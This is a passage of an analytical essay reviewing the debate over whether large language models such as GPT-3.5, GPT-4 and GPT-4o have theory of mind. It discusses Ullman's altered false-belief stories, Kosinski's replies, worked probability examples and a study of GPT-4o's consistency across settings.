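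Developmental psychologists have had the same argument about children. Some young children who fail the usual tasks show signs of theory of mind when researchers reduce the tasks' other demands. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers name the extra demands of a test, add controls that check whether a model can handle them, and measure human performance instead of assuming it is perfect. Pi and colleagues' experiment is a good example of such a control.

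A written story can also mislead in ways that a scene acted out with dolls does not. Hu and colleagues point out that people expect a speaker to mention only what is worth mentioning, so every detail in a text seems relevant. They illustrate this with a version of the transparent-bag story in which Sam can neither smell nor taste what is in the bag. Both facts would be obvious to anyone watching, but in writing they might suggest that Sam has to rely on the label. Ullman's original story may have a milder form of this problem. Ullman called reading the label redundant when Sam can see the contents, and a reader might wonder why the story includes it.

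A reviewer of Strachan and colleagues' paper thought this defence went too far. The reviewer argues in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* that the standard tests also require an understanding of the physical world. To know that Sally has a false belief, a reader must realise that she can't see into a room she has left. If a model gets credit for passing that test, it seems inconsistent to treat the same sort of understanding as unrelated to theory of mind when the model fails Ullman's tests.

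This is a good reply to the claim that physical reasoning has nothing to do with theory of mind, but a weaker reply to the claim that the failures are hard to interpret. In many published stories, someone leaves and an object moves, so a model might pass the standard test by following that pattern, without working out what Sally can see. Such a model would fail Ullman's version, but so would a model that tracks beliefs well and reasons badly about glass. Strachan and colleagues argued similarly in their response that the models might be sticking to a familiar script or might not understand transparency, and that the altered stories alone can't show which.

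Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) favour the first possibility in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter responding to Kosinski. They propose using transparent containers to test whether developers have explicitly trained a model on theory-of-mind tasks. They argue that such a model would attribute false beliefs wherever a story had the familiar structure. Ullman had run essentially this test more than two years earlier, and text-davinci-003 made the predicted error on both direct prompts. But a model could also learn this pattern from Sally-Anne stories in ordinary text, without any special training. The human results further complicate the argument, since people gave the same answer to the transparent transfer stories.

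The reviewer also objected that the models seemed "much worse than people" on the altered stories and asked whether models and people made the same kinds of mistakes. In reply, Strachan and colleagues pointed to follow-up experiments on a different test, which involves recognising tactless remarks, but they left the question open for Ullman's stories. Hu and colleagues also note in a footnote that the models did significantly worse than people. They ask whether researchers should stress that both make mistakes or that people make fewer.

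The testimony stories are the best evidence for stressing the difference between the models and people. They involve no transparent containers and no change of preposition, and people passed them while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed. But GPT-4's failure depended on the wording. It had answered most of Shapira and colleagues' stories of this type correctly. In Kosinski's version, where Mark phones after the move and the sentence about what John doesn't know is removed, GPT-4 predicted in all 1,000 completions that John would look in the box. GPT-4 could use what a character had heard, but less reliably than people when the message came before the move and another sentence seemed to contradict it.

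## How much should a few failures count against many successes?

Text-davinci-003 solved about nine in ten of Kosinski's original tasks, and Ullman responded by altering two of them. He expected defenders of the model to dismiss his variations as outliers, since twenty successes seem to outweigh one failure. He countered with an example in which someone says a machine has learned to multiply, while others suspect it has only memorized questions and answers. The machine gets 100 easy products right, such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, and then fails on 213 × 261. Its average is still above 99%, but a general method of multiplying would have worked on the larger numbers too, so the failure suggests that the machine never learned one.

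How much a failure should count depends on the kind of error. A person who answers 55,493 when the correct product is 55,593 can probably multiply and has slipped on a digit. Text-davinci-003's errors looked less like slips, because on the direct prompt it gave the label or the old location every time.

In his revised study, Kosinski objected that Ullman had offered anecdotes, when claims about models need statistics. He compared the tasks a model cannot solve to white swans and the tasks it can solve to black ones. Finding a few white swans, he wrote, doesn't prove that there are no black swans or reveal the ratio of white to black.

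Both points are correct, but Ullman had disputed neither. He accepted that the model solved the original tasks, and he was asking what kind of process had produced the right answers, not estimating how often the model failed. A machine that has memorized its times tables can get 100 products right without calculating any of them. Kosinski's reply works better against a reader who concludes from eight stories that the model usually fails.

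Kosinski's own scoring also relies on something like Ullman's principle. He scores each task all or nothing, because a model that treated every character as mistaken would pass the false-belief stories and fail the controls. One wrong answer therefore fails a task even if the other fifteen are right. He averages only across tasks. Kosinski also agrees that mistakes can be informative, and suggests adding characters to the stories to find out how many minds a model can track.

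### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows when one failure should outweigh many passes. Suppose a model is either a general reasoner, which works out what each character knows, or a template-follower, which has learned how false-belief stories usually end. The probabilities below are made up for illustration.

| Result | General reasoner | Template-follower | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
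| Passes a standard story | 98% | 95% | reasoner, 1.03 to 1 |
| Passes an altered story | 98% | 5% | reasoner, about 20 to 1 |
| Fails an altered story | 2% | 95% | template-follower, about 48 to 1 |

Twenty passes on standard stories favour the reasoner by only about 1.9 to 1 (a factor of about 1.03 per pass), because a template-follower would pass nearly all of them too. After a single failure on an altered story, the odds are about 25 to 1 against the reasoner. On these numbers, Ullman is right that averaging the 21 results would be a mistake. But a pass on an altered story is also much stronger evidence than a pass on a standard one, because the two kinds of model answer altered stories differently.

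The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that a genuine reasoner almost never fails the altered story. If a genuine reasoner fails it half the time, because the wording is confusing or it reasons badly about glass, the failure favours the template-follower by only 1.9 to 1, which almost exactly cancels the evidence from the twenty passes. People failed the versions of 2A and 2B that Strachan and colleagues gave them, so a model's failure on those is weak evidence that it follows a template. Its failure on the testimony stories, which people passed, is stronger evidence.

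Selection also matters, which gives Kosinski's complaint about anecdotes some force. Ullman did not list every change he tried. If a researcher tries 20 altered stories and reports only that at least one produced an error, a general reasoner with a 2% failure rate would make at least one error about a third of the time (1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33). The report would then favour the template-follower by only about 3 to 1. But Ullman reported eight failures, and collecting that many from such a reasoner would take about 400 attempts. That calculation wrongly treats the failures as independent. A model that doesn't understand transparency will fail both 1A and 2A for the same reason.

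Kosinski also argued that no set of failures could prove that language models lack theory of mind, because a study can reject the null hypothesis (here, that the ability is absent) or fail to reject it, but can never prove it. That is true, but failures can still make one explanation much more likely than another, as the example shows. Ullman himself concluded that theory of mind had "probably not" emerged.

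### Should doubt be the default?

Ullman also thought that researchers should presume strongly that a model has not developed theory of mind, rather than treat the two possibilities as equally likely. He argued that people readily see minds where there are none. They see faces in clouds and attribute mental states to the wind and to germs. Hu and colleagues cite a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which people watched simple shapes move around and attributed goals and even emotions to them. A program that writes fluently about Sam's disappointment is likely to trigger the same habit.

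The bias is a good reason to test carefully, but a weaker reason to start with a low probability. It affects how observers interpret a conversation, but if the tester fixed the right answer in advance, it doesn't affect whether "popcorn" or "chocolate" gets the higher probability. It can also affect how researchers interpret longer texts. In Kosinski's preprint, text-davinci-003 went on to write that Sam was mistaken and should have looked inside the bag. Kosinski took this to suggest that the model understood where her false belief came from, but a model could also have learned that such stories tend to continue this way.

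A low starting probability needs support from facts about the models. Ullman mentions that children receive orders of magnitude less input than a language model and are probably structured differently. Kosinski had reasons for starting higher. Human language often describes people with different beliefs, as in "Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy", so a model that learns to continue it would benefit from tracking those beliefs. He also pointed out that theory of mind and language ability are linked in people. These reasons bear on whether the starting probability should be low or high, but they don't determine a specific value.

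Researchers who study animals have had a similar dispute. Pang and colleagues discuss Morgan's Canon, the rule that an animal's behaviour should be explained by simpler mental processes where possible. They concede that the rule may lack justification, but also warn against overlooking what simple learned associations can do. They propose combining several kinds of evidence, and think it may be premature to credit models with theory of mind until researchers have ruled out simpler explanations.

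The starting probability may matter less than the choice of tests. Suppose a sceptic initially gives the general reasoner in the example a 1% chance. Twenty passes on standard stories raise this to just under 2%, while three passes on independent altered stories would raise it from 1% to about 99%. So even someone with a strong presumption against theory of mind could change their mind quickly, as long as they accept that the altered stories are a fair test.

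### Kosinski's dilemma and Ullman's way out

Ullman expected that later models might pass his variations, and he wanted to address in advance what that would show. Kosinski had argued that either the standard tests are valid and models that pass them have theory of mind, or psychologists must reconsider what the tests have been measuring in people. Ullman proposed a third option, that a test can be valid for people and still be a poor guide to machines, because judgements about minds can take account of the process behind the behaviour. He wrote that we are entitled to ignore a recording that wishes us a nice day when a simple detector triggers it, but that it would be rude to ignore a person who said the same thing.

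Ullman drew on the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block defined psychologism as the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation, and one could still lack intelligence. Block described a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and looks up its next reply.

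Hu, Sosa and Ullman give a more modest example. In the mirror test, a researcher puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and puts a mirror in front of them. If they touch their own forehead rather than the reflection, that counts as a sign of self-recognition. Suppose an engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot passes the test, and the engineer announces that either the robot recognizes itself or the test is invalid for people, but neither conclusion follows.

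The robot example shows that Kosinski's two options are not the only ones. It also shows how a good variation can expose the robot's rule, because the same robot would touch its forehead if the red dot were on the wall. But the robot is easy to judge because the engineer wrote its rule and can read it. Nobody wrote a comparable rule for language models, so the analogy shows that a model could pass without theory of mind, not that any particular model does.

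Kosinski's second option can also be tested, and *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes how Sean Trott and others did so. They measured how strongly GPT-3 favoured one answer over another in a false-belief story, and asked whether these preferences could explain how people answered. If they could, exposure to language might in principle be enough to produce the human results. If what the character knew still affected people's answers after accounting for GPT-3's preferences, people were probably using something more. According to Hu and colleagues, GPT-3 did poorly at matching or explaining the human answers. This somewhat supports Ullman's view that the tests measure something in people that a model's word statistics don't supply, although a stronger model might explain more.

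### Matching behaviour or matching computation

Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from two standards for having theory of mind. They describe people as using a function *f* to infer someone's mental states from their observed actions, and a model as using a function *f′*. Under the first standard, behaviour matching, a model has theory of mind if the outputs of *f′* agree with those of *f*, so that it attributes the same beliefs and desires to characters as people do. Under the second, computation matching, *f′* must also be the same kind of function as *f*, so that the model reaches its answers by the kind of process people use.

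By the first standard, the evidence for some models is strong. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) compared five models with adults on nested questions about what one person thinks another believes. GPT-4 reached adult level overall and did better than adults on six-level inferences. The second standard would require evidence about how GPT-4 reached its answers.

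Hu and colleagues suggest that most positive claims rest on behaviour matching and most negative ones on computation matching, so both can be true. This doesn't quite fit Ullman's variations, because a model that fails a story people pass also fails to match their behaviour. Computation matching is also difficult to apply, because psychologists disagree about what *f* is. People may have something like a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, and reason backwards from an action to its causes. They may instead imagine what they would do themselves, or infer mental states more directly from visible cues. Hu and colleagues also note that people sometimes use a lookup table, as many do when multiplying small numbers.

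Kosinski prefers to judge by behaviour. He cites Alan Turing and Daniel Dennett, who argued that we have no other way to tell whether anyone else thinks, and he discusses John Searle's objection. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following written instructions. From outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, although the person inside does not. Kosinski agrees that there is no understanding in the room, but he argues that the room resembles a single neuron more than a whole network.

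To show this, Kosinski imagines a Chinese speaker's brain with a tiny room in place of each neuron. A worker in each room follows instructions that reproduce exactly what the neuron did. He thinks this replica would understand Chinese and have theory of mind, even though none of the workers would. He then imagines building the replica up from a single room. Along the way, it becomes a network of millions of rooms that learns to predict the next word and solves false-belief tasks. He argues that theory of mind has to appear at some point in this process, and he leaves readers to decide whether current models have reached that point.

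The thought experiment is a good argument against the idea that only biological brains could have theory of mind. Ullman doesn't hold that idea; he wrote that any human mental ability could in principle be replicated in silicon. The thought experiment is a weaker argument for judging by behaviour, because the replica reproduces what each neuron does and so matches the brain's computation as well as its behaviour. Kosinski also calls it preposterous to credit a single room with mental abilities "even if it could tackle ToM [theory-of-mind] tasks". If so, passing the tests is not enough to show theory of mind by his own standard either.

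His practical point is stronger. A machine that tracks beliefs successfully can give better advice or manipulate people more effectively, whatever process it uses. But the process still matters for predicting what it will do in untested situations.

### Why Ullman published no benchmark

Ullman anticipated the complaint that he had provided no systematic set of tests. He described how to build one, by varying what characters can see, what trusted people tell them and whose beliefs the question is about. But he declined to build it, because developers could then train a model on many such examples. The model might learn to handle the likely questions without learning to reason about minds, and a list of its weak points would help it do that. In a footnote, he apologized to future researchers because his own paper probably had the same effect.

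Hu and colleagues later called this problem "training away". They imagine a multiplication program that adds each problem it gets wrong, with the correct answer, to a lookup table. Its score keeps rising, but its method stays the same. They worry most about models such as GPT-4, which outsiders can use only through a company's servers, because the company can keep updating the model on the examples people send. They recommend testing openly available models that stay fixed. They give no case of a developer training away failures on Ullman's stories.

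Kosinski, however, calls exposure to similar stories inevitable and central to his argument, because he thinks that models may acquire theory of mind by learning from stories about people with false beliefs, as children partly do. Training on examples therefore can't by itself show that a model lacks theory of mind. The multiplication program has learned nothing general because it still fails on every product missing from its table. But if a model trained on stories about transparent bags also handled a new situation in which someone could see the truth, it would have learned more than the examples.

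The worry about training exposes Ullman's position to a serious objection, which is that no test score could refute a sceptic who treats every failure as revealing and every later pass as the result of training. The worked example shows that such a sceptic would be wrong to discount only the passes, because both results lose most of their value as evidence if the examples have leaked. Suppose that training raises the template-follower's pass rate on an altered story from 5% to 95%. A pass now favours the reasoner by only 1.03 to 1, as the sceptic says, but a failure now favours the template-follower by only 2.5 to 1, down from about 48 to 1.

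Ullman did not specify what would change his mind. Pang and colleagues came closer to doing so by asking for tests with "radically different patterns" from the published ones, rather than just new characters and objects. De Haan and colleagues' new stories would only partly meet this standard, since they kept Ullman's changes.

### Testing for a consistent model of minds

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) proposed a test that a language model could pass without reasoning as people do. They treat theory of mind as a single model of how mental states cause behaviour. Anyone who has this model should be able to use it in different situations, both to predict actions and to explain them. In November 2024 they tested whether GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that May, could do this.

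In the first setting used by Muchovej and colleagues, a character called Jason stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The researchers created 243 combinations by varying what was in the containers, what Jason believed was in them and which fruit he liked. They then asked GPT-4o which container he would open. Its predictions agreed better with a rule-based model of human reasoning than with simpler models that left out beliefs, desires or the effort of walking. The test was fairly easy, since the human-like answer was the nearby box in 85% of cases.

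The second setting had the same logical structure, with films in place of fruit and waiting in place of walking. The character was at a film festival and had to choose between a film that started in 5 minutes and one that started in 90. If GPT-4o had been applying one general model of minds, its answers in the first setting should have closely predicted its answers in the second. But the correlation between its predictions of what the character would do in the two settings was only 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. When GPT-4o inferred mental states from actions, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs but only 0.18 for desires.

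Muchovej and colleagues then checked whether GPT-4o's explanations were consistent with its predictions. If it inferred from Jason's choice that he liked apples, it should also predict that choice for someone who liked apples. It could pass even if the inference was wrong by human standards. GPT-4o fell short of the near-perfect agreement they expected in both settings.

This partly answers the charge that nothing could count against the sceptic, because Muchovej and colleagues said what a positive result would look like, and a model could have produced it. Their study also doesn't depend on a trick detail such as a transparent bag. Its main limit is that they tested only one model, and GPT-5 had been out for six months when the paper appeared in February 2026. They predict, but haven't shown, that other models will perform similarly.

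The two settings may also differ more than they seem to. Waiting an extra 85 minutes for a film is a bigger sacrifice than walking 50 steps for an orange, so a sensible reasoner might not treat the choices alike. Muchovej and colleagues themselves suggest that the change from effort to time probably explains why GPT-4o agreed less well with the human-like model in the second setting. They compared GPT-4o with rules meant to capture human judgement and report no answers from people, so it is unclear how closely a person's answers would correlate with those rules.
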